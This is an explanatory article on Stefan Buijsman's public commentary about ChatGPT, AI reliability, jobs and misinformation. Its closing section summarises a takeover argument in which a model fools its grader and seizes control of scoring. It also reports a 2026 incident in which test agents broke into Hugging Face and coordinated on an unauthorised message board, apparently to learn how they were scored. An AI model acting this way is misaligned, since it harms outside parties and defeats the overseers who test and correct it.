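# Stefan Buijsman's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Netherlands

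## Who Stefan Buijsman is and where he has spoken about AI

Stefan Buijsman (born 1995) is a Dutch philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He studies what people need to know about an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they can use it responsibly, and since 2020 he has written and spoken about AI for people without technical training. His public commentary covers the reliability of AI systems, their effects on work and society, and the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements depend on how risky a use of AI is.

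Much of that commentary is older than ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound or code) to a mass public. The childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*, had given the Dutch a reason to argue about algorithms well before then. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of software that scored applicants for risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Buijsman, who had come to AI from the philosophy of mathematics, took up his post in Delft four months later.

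### From mathematics to AI

As a boy, Buijsman wanted to be an astronomer, and at fifteen he began studying astronomy and computer science in Leiden, his birthplace. He dropped astronomy because he lacked the patience to repeat the same experiment twenty times, he explains in TU Delft's profile of his work, *Algorithms can you trust them or not*. He finished the computer science degree and, through an honours programme, took enough philosophy courses to enter the philosophy master's, which he completed at eighteen. TU Delft's *Stefan Buijsman*, a short biography for the university's online courses, lists his fields in the master's as epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of language and of mathematics.

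He then moved to Sweden and earned a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics at Stockholm University at the age of 20. Recruitment Tech, a Dutch trade site for recruiters, reports that he finished in a year and a half instead of the usual four, and calls him the youngest person to earn a doctorate in Sweden. Delta, TU Delft's news platform, makes a similar claim, but neither outlet gives a source for it. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher and worked with psychologists on how children learn to count.

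In those years he also began to write for the general public. *Het Rekenrijk* (2018), with Govrien Oldenburger, is a children's adventure story about mathematics. *Plussen en minnen* (2018) covers the history of mathematics and its uses in daily life, and according to Recruitment Tech, publishers in more than 20 countries bought the rights. His third book, *AI: Alsmaar intelligenter* ("ever more intelligent", with the initials AI), appeared in June 2020, when he was still a researcher in the philosophy of mathematics. On his TU Delft staff page, *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*, he says his move into AI research followed from the book.

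Buijsman moved to TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management in May 2021 as an assistant professor in the section for ethics and philosophy of technology. He says in the university's profile of him that fundamental research had started to bother him and that he wanted work with a direct effect on people. By February 2025 he was an associate professor, according to *Contributors* (Smuha, 2025), the author notes to a volume from Cambridge University Press.

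Most of his own research concerns explainability, or how far people can find out why an AI system gave a particular result. When a system labels someone a fraud or advises against hiring an applicant, anyone who asks why may find only a mass of calculations. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a good explanation and when a person is entitled to believe a result. Buijsman turns their accounts into design requirements specifying what an AI tool must be able to tell its user, then tries to build tools that meet them with computer scientists. TU Delft's *Digital Society in current affairs* lists his methods as including conceptual analysis, surveys and studies of how people interact with computers. With Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju, he studied how a system's stated accuracy affects how much people rely on it (2023). In a 2024 study, he and five co-authors assessed ChatGPT's answers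 to questions in natural science and engineering.

His other main job is at the TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre, where engineers and ethicists work with government bodies and companies. TU Delft announced the centre in May 2022 as an initiative of Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology, and did not mention Buijsman. Buijsman calls himself a co-founder on his staff page, and by 2025 he was managing the centre. The idea behind the centre is that engineers can't build for a value like "transparency" until someone settles what it means in a given setting, since it may mean one thing in the pharmaceutical industry and another in recruitment. The team can then write that meaning down as a requirement and check whether a system meets it. Early partners included banks that wanted to detect suspicious transactions, and UWV, the agency that pays Dutch unemployment and disability benefits.

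In a profile in Delta, Buijsman said the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had so few intensive care staff that half of the rooms stood empty. The centre was exploring whether AI systems could help the same number of staff look after more patients. He said this would be tough to do responsibly with stakes that high.

### Neural networks, large language models and ChatGPT

Nearly all the systems Buijsman talks about are neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. His own example is the recognition of dogs. A photograph enters the program as a long list of numbers that record the colour of each point in the image. The network multiplies these numbers by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, and produces a score for "dog". The score is worthless at first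 because the strengths are random. During training, the program compares its score for each photograph with the right answer and shifts every connection a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After a million photographs it recognises most dogs, although nobody has given it a rule about ears or tails. Its decisions are difficult to explain because everything it has learned is stored in a huge collection of unlabelled numbers.

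A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Given the opening "The capital of the Netherlands is", the model computes a probability for every word and piece of a word in its vocabulary. "Amsterdam" should get a high probability, and "The Hague", where the government sits, a lower one. Developers don't need to label the training examples by hand, because the next word in the text serves as the right answer. When the model writes, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A page of prose takes many hundreds of repetitions.

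ChatGPT is a chatbot built on such models. The American company OpenAI launched it in November 2022, according to Tilburg University's *ChatGPT* page for students and staff. OpenAI took a model that continues texts and trained it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. The basic procedure produces true and false sentences in the same way, and both are fluent. In *ChatGPT*, an article for the Flemish academy of language and literature, the Flemish linguist Daelemans (2023) described the result as an impressive command of language with occasional incorrect information. Current versions can also search the web, run code and work through intermediate steps before they answer. Remarks about ChatGPT from 2023 therefore describe a much weaker program than today's.

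### What he has said in public, and when

Much of Buijsman's recorded commentary predates ChatGPT's launch. Besides the book, the university profile and the two *Delta* articles, the record includes a keynote to recruiters and two pieces in *Filosofie Magazine*, a national magazine for general readers. TU Delft's *News & Events* page announced the two pieces in early 2022. In TU Delft's *InDetail*, an explanatory feature, he discusses how a computer can drive a car or write a news story.

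| Date | Item | Kind of source | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | *AI: Alsmaar intelligenter* | Popular science book | Before its launch |
| 19 November 2020 | Keynote at the Recruitment Tech Event | Trade press | Before its launch |
| Probably 2021 or early 2022 | Profile, "Algorithms: can you trust them or not" | University publicity | Not mentioned |
| February 2022 | Column on algorithms and stop buttons, *Filosofie Magazine* | National magazine | Before its launch |
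| March 2022 | Piece on discriminating algorithms, *Filosofie Magazine* | National magazine | Before its launch |
| May or June 2023 | Delta interview on the AI Act | University journalism | Discussed by name |
| 2023 | Delta portrait | University journalism | Not mentioned |
| Undated, by spring 2024 | *InDetail* feature | University publicity | Unclear |

The book explains the strengths and pitfalls of AI to lay readers. Buijsman spoke on the same theme when he closed the Recruitment Tech Event, held online that year. Recruiters were then starting to encounter software that conducts job interviews or picks the best candidate from a pile of CVs, and the organisers had asked him whether AI would take over the recruiter's role. He told Recruitment Tech beforehand that it was important for recruiters to see how they could improve their existing processes, and that this did not really require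 difficult mathematics. He wanted everyone to understand what they were dealing with.

In the talk, according to Recruitment Tech, he was fairly reassuring about AI in general. But he also said that AI discriminates and has trouble understanding what people say and how the world works, which he saw in photographs and in the texts that computers write automatically. This is his earliest dated remark in this record on machine-written text, two years before ChatGPT. The trade site was selling tickets to the event, so its articles are reliable for the date and theme but include no critical questions to the speaker.

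The two magazine pieces followed in 2022. In the first, a column, Buijsman explained why it is a problem that an algorithm has no emergency brake. The second closed a series on AI and discussed what to do about algorithms that, like people, discriminate. TU Delft posted notices of the pieces on 4 February and 29 March, before ChatGPT was released.

The university profile is the fullest statement of Buijsman's general views, but it is undated. It most likely dates from between the middle of 2021 and the spring of 2022. Buijsman refers in it to his move in May 2021 as past, so it cannot be earlier than that, and it was online by the spring of 2024, when TU Delft's *News, Media & Events* page for his section linked to it. The profile doesn't mention the Digital Ethics Centre, which opened in May 2022, or ChatGPT, even though Buijsman talks in it about computers that write articles as well as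 a journalist does. Omissions are weak evidence, but a university writer who covered that subject in 2023 is unlikely to have left ChatGPT out.

The *Delta* interview can be dated much more precisely. The interviewer writes that Buijsman has worked in Delft for over two years, which points to May 2023 at the earliest, and that the European Parliament will vote on the AI Act in June. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, so the interview dates from the last weeks before the vote, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch. It is also the most probing of these texts, because the journalist asks whether the law's demands are achievable and whether Europe can stop a technology at all.

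The *Delta* portrait is from about the same time. In it, Buijsman says he has been in Delft for "a bit more than two years" and discusses his nomination for a young scientists' award from the Dutch edition of *New Scientist*, which had 15 candidates. The University of Groningen's *Harish Vedantham and Casper van der Kooi nominated for 'Wetenschapstalent 2023'* describes the 2023 award, which also had 15 candidates. The portrait links to the AI Act interview, so it probably appeared later. It wrongly dates his AI book to 2019; *Delta*'s own interview gives 2020, and the trade press gives June 2020.

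Some of the English quotations may not be Buijsman's own words. TU Delft's *Stories of Artificial Intelligence* also has the profile in Dutch, titled "Kun je algoritmes wel of niet vertrouwen?", so the English text may be a translation. The AI Act interview reads like a translation in places, for instance where Buijsman warns that conflicts "risk to end up in endlessly long lawsuits". *Delta* marked the portrait "English only", so its wording is probably closest to what he said. Individual English words in the other two are weaker evidence of his own phrasing.

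No interview or article by him in a national newspaper, or on Dutch radio or television, has come to light, though some may exist. The media list on his staff page contains only a teaching award from March 2024 and omits even the *Filosofie Magazine* pieces. Mondai's event announcement *Promoting Meaningful Human-AI Interactions* (2024) names him only as one of two moderators, and no opinion of his from the event is recorded. The evidence for his views comes mainly from the university profile and the two *Delta* articles, along with the trade press for 2020. His one documented public discussion of ChatGPT by name is the interview of May or June 2023.

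## When Buijsman thinks an AI's answer can be trusted

Buijsman gives his fullest account of when to trust an AI system in TU Delft's profile of him. He starts from the claim that people have a general understanding of how the world works, which computers lack completely because they only look for patterns in huge amounts of data. Even after seeing a million photographs of dogs, he says, a program can fail to recognise a new breed or a dog that looks slightly odd. He adds that the first Teslas failed to recognise stop signs with a sticker over part of them. A human driver still recognises the sign, knowing what it is for and that people put stickers on things.

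Missing context causes similar mistakes. Under its ban on nude photographs, Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", the famous picture of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The software could detect nudity but had no information about the war.

These mistakes would matter less if users could spot them, but users can't get a clear explanation of why a system gave a certain result. Buijsman's research on explainability addresses this problem. He concludes that AI becomes dangerous "when we accept its results unquestioningly". In his *Delta* portrait, he applies this to AI systems used for government benefits, recruitment and pricing, saying that we shouldn't "just let them do their thing".

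The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow from the AI's lack of understanding alone. People are right to trust a thermometer because it has long been accurate in conditions they know, even though it understands nothing and few of them could explain how it works. The lack of understanding matters because it makes a good record less informative. If a network has learned only surface patterns, 99% accuracy on test photographs is weak evidence that it will recognise a dog unlike those in the test, and nobody can tell in advance which dog that will be. On this reading, Buijsman's claim is about how well past success carries over to unfamiliar cases, which researchers can test without first settling what understanding is.

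### The New Zealand insurer

Buijsman's example of good practice is an insurer in New Zealand that uses an algorithm to approve claims. If the algorithm does not approve a claim, human assessors judge it without help from the computer. The insurer can therefore always give reasons for a rejection.

His description of the company fits the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that insures people in New Zealand against accidental injury, though he doesn't name it. In a technical summary of its system, ACC (2018) reported that staff processed over two million claims a year and accepted more than 96% of them. Most of that work was routine, and the new system was meant to take it over.

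The system gives a number to each feature of a claim, including the diagnosis, the delay before the claim came in, certain words in the accident description and the patient's age. The diagnosis counts for far more than all the other features combined. The system adds the numbers to get a total, *s*, and converts it into a probability with the standard logistic regression formula, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, this is the probability that a human assessor would accept the claim. The system normally approves claims above a threshold and sends those well below it to staff. It cannot decline a claim. A man who sprains his ankle while walking the dog gets a text message saying he is covered, while a hernia after a fall goes to an assessor, because accidents seldom cause hernias. ACC approves 92% of general cover claims automatically, according to its *How we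 use algorithms to improve customer experience*.

This arrangement prevents unexplained refusals because every refusal comes from a person who can state the grounds and whom the claimant can challenge.

Two design choices that Buijsman doesn't mention also help. ACC chose logistic regression partly because it is transparent. Staff can see how much each feature added to a score, which they couldn't do with a neural network. ACC also gave very rare diagnoses a large negative number, so those claims always reach a person. This addresses the problem of the unfamiliar dog, because the system never approves a kind of injury it has hardly any data on.

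Assessors don't look at claims the system has accepted, so they don't catch wrong approvals. ACC tolerates this on purpose. If a claim falls just below the threshold, a second model estimates its complexity, and the system accepts simple claims anyway because they cost too little to justify a closer look. ACC can also reopen a decision if new information arrives. A wrong approval costs the insurer a small sum and doesn't harm other claimants. In most other settings, it can do more harm. In recruitment, an automatic yes may give someone a place that a better applicant would have had. In cancer screening, a patient wrongly given the all-clear is sent home, which can be fatal. Anyone who copies ACC's approach first has to work out whether wrong approvals or wrong rejections do little harm.

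The human check is also less independent than it sounds, because an assessor who receives a claim can guess that the system had doubts about it. And according to Insurance Business' *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern*, ACC now has AI that recommends next steps in managing claims, so "without computer assistance" describes the decision on cover better than everything that happens to a claimant afterwards.

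### Why a chatbot's text is harder to check

Most of Buijsman's examples in the profile are systems that classify things, such as by whether they show a dog or involve fraud. His rule is easy enough to apply to a chatbot, but the insurer's procedure is much harder to transfer.

ACC's system produces one decision per claim, with a score. A chatbot that answers a question about housing benefit may make twenty separate statements about income limits, ages and deadlines. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, all twenty are right in about 67% of answers (0.98^20). The other third contain at least one mistake, and nothing in the wording shows the reader where it is.

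Large language models also have no ready-made score for whether a statement is true that developers could set a threshold on. Their probabilities are for the next piece of text, so a falsehood repeated on thousands of web pages can get a high probability. Developers can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, but it can give the same wrong answer every time.

With a chatbot, the second assessment is usually made by the reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer and has already read the chatbot's version. The nearest thing to an independent check is to open the sources the chatbot links to. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do this.

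### The Delft test of early ChatGPT

Buijsman helped to measure how much checking ChatGPT needed in its first months. *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering* (Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which the people who set the questions also marked the answers. The final version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in February 2024.

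The team emailed 900 academic staff at five TU Delft faculties, and 198 took part. Each supplied three questions: one that a Bachelor student should find easy, one at Master level, and one open research question, which the team called PhD level. A script asked ChatGPT each of the 594 questions in a new conversation and kept the first answer. The participants then scored the answers to their own questions on nine criteria, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

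Scientific correctness averaged 3.51. On the team's scale, 3 means "partly correct" and 4 "mostly correct", so the paper's abstract is a little generous in calling the average "mostly correct". Bachelor questions scored 3.76, Master questions 3.35 and research questions 3.43. The participants' comments suggest why open research questions scored higher than Master questions. Eleven participants remarked that ChatGPT listed established findings without interpreting them, and such a list can be correct without answering the question. Completeness fell from 3.51 for Bachelor questions to 2.93 for Master questions and 2.85 for research questions.

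The scores varied even more by skill. The quality of the English averaged 4.17, while "critical attitude", which covers whether an answer questions its own reliability, averaged 2.11, the lowest of the nine. The second figure is less reliable because about half of the participants thought the criterion didn't apply to their questions. But ChatGPT also never replied in the test that it didn't know, even though participants rated 37 of its answers "completely incorrect". It did refuse to say how to make the drug MDMA, but on the grounds that the request was inappropriate. ACC's system, by contrast, passes on the cases it can't handle.

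The test's strengths were its new questions, its range of fields, and markers who knew the subject. But only one person marked each answer, knowing it came from ChatGPT, and there were no student answers for comparison. Users also have to decide whether to trust a single answer, and an average score is little help with that. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues gave the example of a bridge that collapses because of a wrong load calculation, and concluded that people must always review the answers critically.

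The team used versions of ChatGPT from between 15 December 2022 and 9 February 2023. These were built on GPT-3.5, which could not give references for its answers. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 before the marking was finished. The scores can't be used to judge a current model, though newer models may still give wrong answers confidently.

### News questions and the measurements of 2026

It had not disappeared by mid-2025. That year the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, including the Dutch NOS/NPO, asked the assistants 30 questions about the news, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

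They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. An "issue" is broader than a factual error. The most common significant problem was sourcing (31%), for example a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 36% for ChatGPT. Because the links are often faulty, readers may not be able to check a chatbot's answer by following them.

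In one example that would have fit in Buijsman's profile, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as news. The joke was on the right subject, but a French listener would have known that the programme was a comedy.

Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added, the assistants also refused only 17, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round. Still, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The broadcasters are not neutral, since they compete with chatbots for an audience and want regulators to act. But they published their criteria and many of the answers, and the large differences between questions suggest that the journalists weren't simply marking everything down. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of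 answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, against 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Newer tests show the same unevenness. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in 2026 when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive political topics. The recurring faults were outdated facts and missing caveats, such as a rule for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if it applied everywhere. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation the charity had already written about.

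Chatbots' error rates depend heavily on the question, so two other results from the same summer can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. A chatbot's accuracy on propaganda is therefore no reason to trust its answers about pensions.

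The share of people who get news from chatbots rose from about 7% in 2025 to 10% by 2026, according to the Reuters Institute figures in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) and the EBU report. BBC research that the EBU cites found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Buijsman warned about this kind of unquestioned acceptance, and present evidence supports his warning.

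### The mathematical proofs of 2026

His premise about understanding has held up less well. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). These results bear differently on whether a system is capable, whether it is reliable and whether it understands, so they do not by themselves refute Buijsman.

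These answers are decisive evidence of what AI can do. They were new, and specialists had failed to find them for decades, so no system could have copied them from its training data. The Delft team wrote in 2023 that they did not see ChatGPT as a tool for innovative scientific ideas, which was fair for GPT-3.5 but is plainly wrong about the systems of 2026. If "all they do is look for patterns" was meant to set a limit on what computers can achieve, that limit no longer holds.

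Reliability is a separate question, because mathematicians could check the systems' results instead of trusting them. The Navier–Stokes proof was in a form that a separate program could check, and such a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The same summer, Anthropic's model Fable was used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up by brute force. A system can fail a thousand times at such a task and still be useful, because checking removes the failures. These results therefore show what AI can do when someone has a good test for its answers. They don't show how often AI is wrong when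 nobody tests them, and most questions about benefits, health or the news can't be checked this way. Mathematics supports Buijsman's rule in that people accepted the results because they had questioned them.

Whether the systems understand mathematics depends on what "understand" means. If it means being able to use ideas correctly in situations nobody has met before, the proofs are strong evidence that they do, at least in this field, and Buijsman's statement that computers are "totally lacking" in understanding is too strong. If it means having some inner grasp of what the symbols are about, a correct proof can't show whether the systems have it. The Dutch AI professor Pim Haselager doesn't expect genuine understanding any time soon, and says in Vox's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children* that machines can be very powerful without it.

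Buijsman's claim was about a *general* understanding of the world, and he said in the same profile that computers are very good at tasks that need little context. Mathematics involves very little social context, so a system might settle a mathematics problem from 1946 and still mistake a comedian for a news reporter. A better test of his view is whether the newest models still make mistakes like the one about the comedian. The chatbot tests of 2026 can't fully settle that, because people also leave out caveats and use outdated figures.

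## How fast AI changes society and where the danger lies

Buijsman expects computers to change the world slowly because he thinks they lack a general understanding of it. In a TU Delft profile, he responds to the fear that algorithms will take over the world or steal jobs by saying that things are "generally moving far more slowly than we think". He thinks neural networks can take over boring routine tasks, which would give people more time for creative work and for anything that depends on social context or dealing with other people.

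Buijsman says a computer can write a text that nobody can tell from a journalist's, but that this mainly applies to factual pieces, and that investigative journalism and articles explaining social issues need real people. He is also unimpressed by recruitment software that turns applicants' voices, facial expressions and choice of words into an employability score, because expressions are hard to interpret and behaviour varies between cultures. In 2023 he told Delta it was "a bit questionable" how well such software can assess a candidate's emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, supports his doubts, concluding that nobody can reliably infer an emotion from facial movements alone.

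His forecast about pace is harder to test because it has no date or unit. He probably made it in 2021 or early 2022, and "things" could mean either what AI systems can do or what employers do with them, which have changed at very different speeds.

### What AI can do and what employers have changed

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a good measure of the first. It tests AI agents, systems that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps, on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most of the projects are past work by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and it passes if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

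Predictions that AI's abilities would grow slowly were wrong. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the 230 projects that the team keeps secret for scoring, the best score rose from about six projects to about 95.

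The index still leaves out much of the work that Buijsman reserves for people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require physical labour, interaction with other people, or waiting to see results. Even on the remaining projects, Fable 5.2 would produce unacceptable work more than half the time, and a client would need some skill to notice.

Employers have changed much less. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but most of them in a limited or experimental way. Only 31% of the firms using it had noticed a gain in productivity. A lack of uses for it was the main obstacle to going further, according to 38% of firms. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative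 effect on employment.

Max Welling, professor of machine learning in Amsterdam, sees a much faster change. "We are in the middle of a revolution," he says (in Dutch) in an interview announced in *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica* (Baijens, 2026). Welling co-founded CuspAI, which has raised €700 million to build a search engine for new materials, so he has an interest in the claim. But he also works in the field where AI has moved fastest. A laboratory can change its methods within months, while a firm that wants to use AI for its accounting has to reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

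The job figures fit a slow overall change, except for beginners. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do or speed up. In less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The economists find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more.

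Researchers disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed, in response to an earlier version of the study that put the decline at 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data can't settle the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

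The French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, the national statistics agency found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

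None of these studies covers the Netherlands. Many young Dutch people start their careers on temporary contracts, so even the French method, which counts permanent contracts, could miss much of any change there.

Buijsman's forecast was therefore right about total employment up to mid-2026. His view of routine work is less convincing, because it assumes that the people who lose the boring tasks will get the interesting ones. In the American data, employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If beginners used to get that practice through routine work, fewer of them will now have the chance. The job figures end before the release of Fable 5.2, so they can't show how employers will respond to it.

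### Journalism

Newsrooms have divided the work between people and AI roughly as Buijsman expected. According to an interview published by VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, the Flemish magazine *Knack* uses AI to transcribe interviews and ChatGPT to translate foreign articles, and a person then checks the translations. These are routine tasks, and an editor can compare the result with the recording or the original article.

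His distinction between factual pieces and other journalism has held up less well. Around 2021, much automated news consisted of match reports and company results, which programs wrote by putting figures from a database into set sentences. Such a program gets the score right if the database is correct. A large language model can write a fluent explanation of a social issue, a task he thought needed a person, but it can also invent a quotation, so the facts now most need a journalist's attention.

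Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper *NRC*, was blogging about journalism for the media company Mediahuis when he published quotations that AI had invented. He knew that AI makes things up but, according to Observant's *Made-up stuff*, admitted that he had "underestimated the power of AI hallucinations". Even an expert can evidently accept a result without question, at least when it reads well and a deadline is near.

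Investigative journalism supports Buijsman's argument more strongly. AI can search a million leaked documents faster than any reporter, but people still have to persuade frightened civil servants to talk and take legal responsibility for what the newspaper prints. A benchmark that doesn't test dealing with people can't show that AI has taken over this work.

### The fake-news loop

In the same interview with Delta, Buijsman welcomed the European Parliament's plan to include ChatGPT in the AI Act, because such programs make convincing fake news very easy to produce. He described how this could create a loop in which people fill the internet with false messages, algorithms that scan for shared messages pick them up, and more people see and share them. Piek Vossen, a professor of computational lexicology in Amsterdam, had a similar fear a month after ChatGPT's launch. He thought the excitement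 about the program was misplaced, but told de Jong (2022), in *Professor Piek Vossen*, that it "could very well spell the end of the Internet".

There was good evidence for the first step by early 2023. In *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) got ChatGPT to write a polished text claiming that actors had played the victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

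Making text easier to produce doesn't by itself make the loop self-reinforcing. Suppose a platform shows a message to *v* more people each time someone shares it, and each of them shares it with probability *p*. One share then leads to *v* × *p* further shares on average. If 50 people see it and 1% share it, the figure is 0.5, and the message dies out after about two shares in total. A propagandist who posts ten times as many messages gets ten times as many shares, but each message still dies out. Sharing keeps growing only if *v* × *p* exceeds 1, so AI must make people more likely to share a message or make the platform's algorithm show it to more people. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make a related objection in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that false stories were already plentiful and that low demand limits their spread.

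Chatbots have since opened a second route for false messages, which Buijsman's words also fit. Because they search the web for answers, they can pass these messages on to people who never see the original post. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, about a third of the time when its staff asked about them. That September, Verheyden (2025) reported a similar share in *AI-chatbots verspreiden steeds vaker nepnieuws*, also from American research. In NPR's 2026 test, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, but several repeated false claims in Full Fact's test that year. This part of the loop exists, but nobody has shown that it keeps growing.

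Chatbots can also mislead voters without any fake news. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter. It compared the chatbots' advice with that of two established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the main left-wing alliance. They almost never chose the Christian Democratic CDA, even for voters whose views matched its programme. The AP warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

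The test measured advice, not votes, so it can't show that chatbots affected the result. But it points to a danger outside Buijsman's loop. Fact-checkers can find a false post because it is public, whereas a chatbot gives its advice in private, and a voter advised to pick the wrong party has no false message to report.

### Whether the danger lies in use

Buijsman is not pessimistic about AI. He says it can help find illegal fishing and logging on satellite images, diagnose lung cancer, and give blind people new possibilities through voice assistants. He also thinks it improves earthquake prediction, which is too generous, because detecting small tremors is very different from knowing when the next big earthquake will come. He credits AI with removing hate speech from YouTube and Facebook, although he says in the same profile that computers find it hard to judge whether a tweet is racist.

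Buijsman bases his main argument on face recognition. The same cameras that help police trace a missing child help the Chinese state monitor the Uyghurs. He concludes that "the greatest danger of artificial intelligence lies in how we use it". He says algorithms do not inherently discriminate; people choose the data, decide when a system is good enough and when to intervene, and make it easy or hard to object. The philosopher Gerben Bakker takes a similar view, describing the AI "monster" mainly as a reflection of human failings.

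By 2023 Buijsman thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. He told Delta that much of the debate focused on AI taking over the world "and not at all on the practical things", such as decisions on benefits. In October 2026 HP/De Tijd's *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* opened with the observation that talk of AI destroying humanity was getting louder.

Some of that talk comes from people who helped to build the technology. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. His worry starts with how developers train models. They score a model's behaviour and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score is only a stand-in for what people want. If a model scores well by fooling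 the grader, training makes it more likely to fool the grader again. A more capable model has more ways to do this, and in the worst case the surest way to a high score is to take control of the scoring and keep people from taking it back.

An incident in July 2026 gave this argument some support. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

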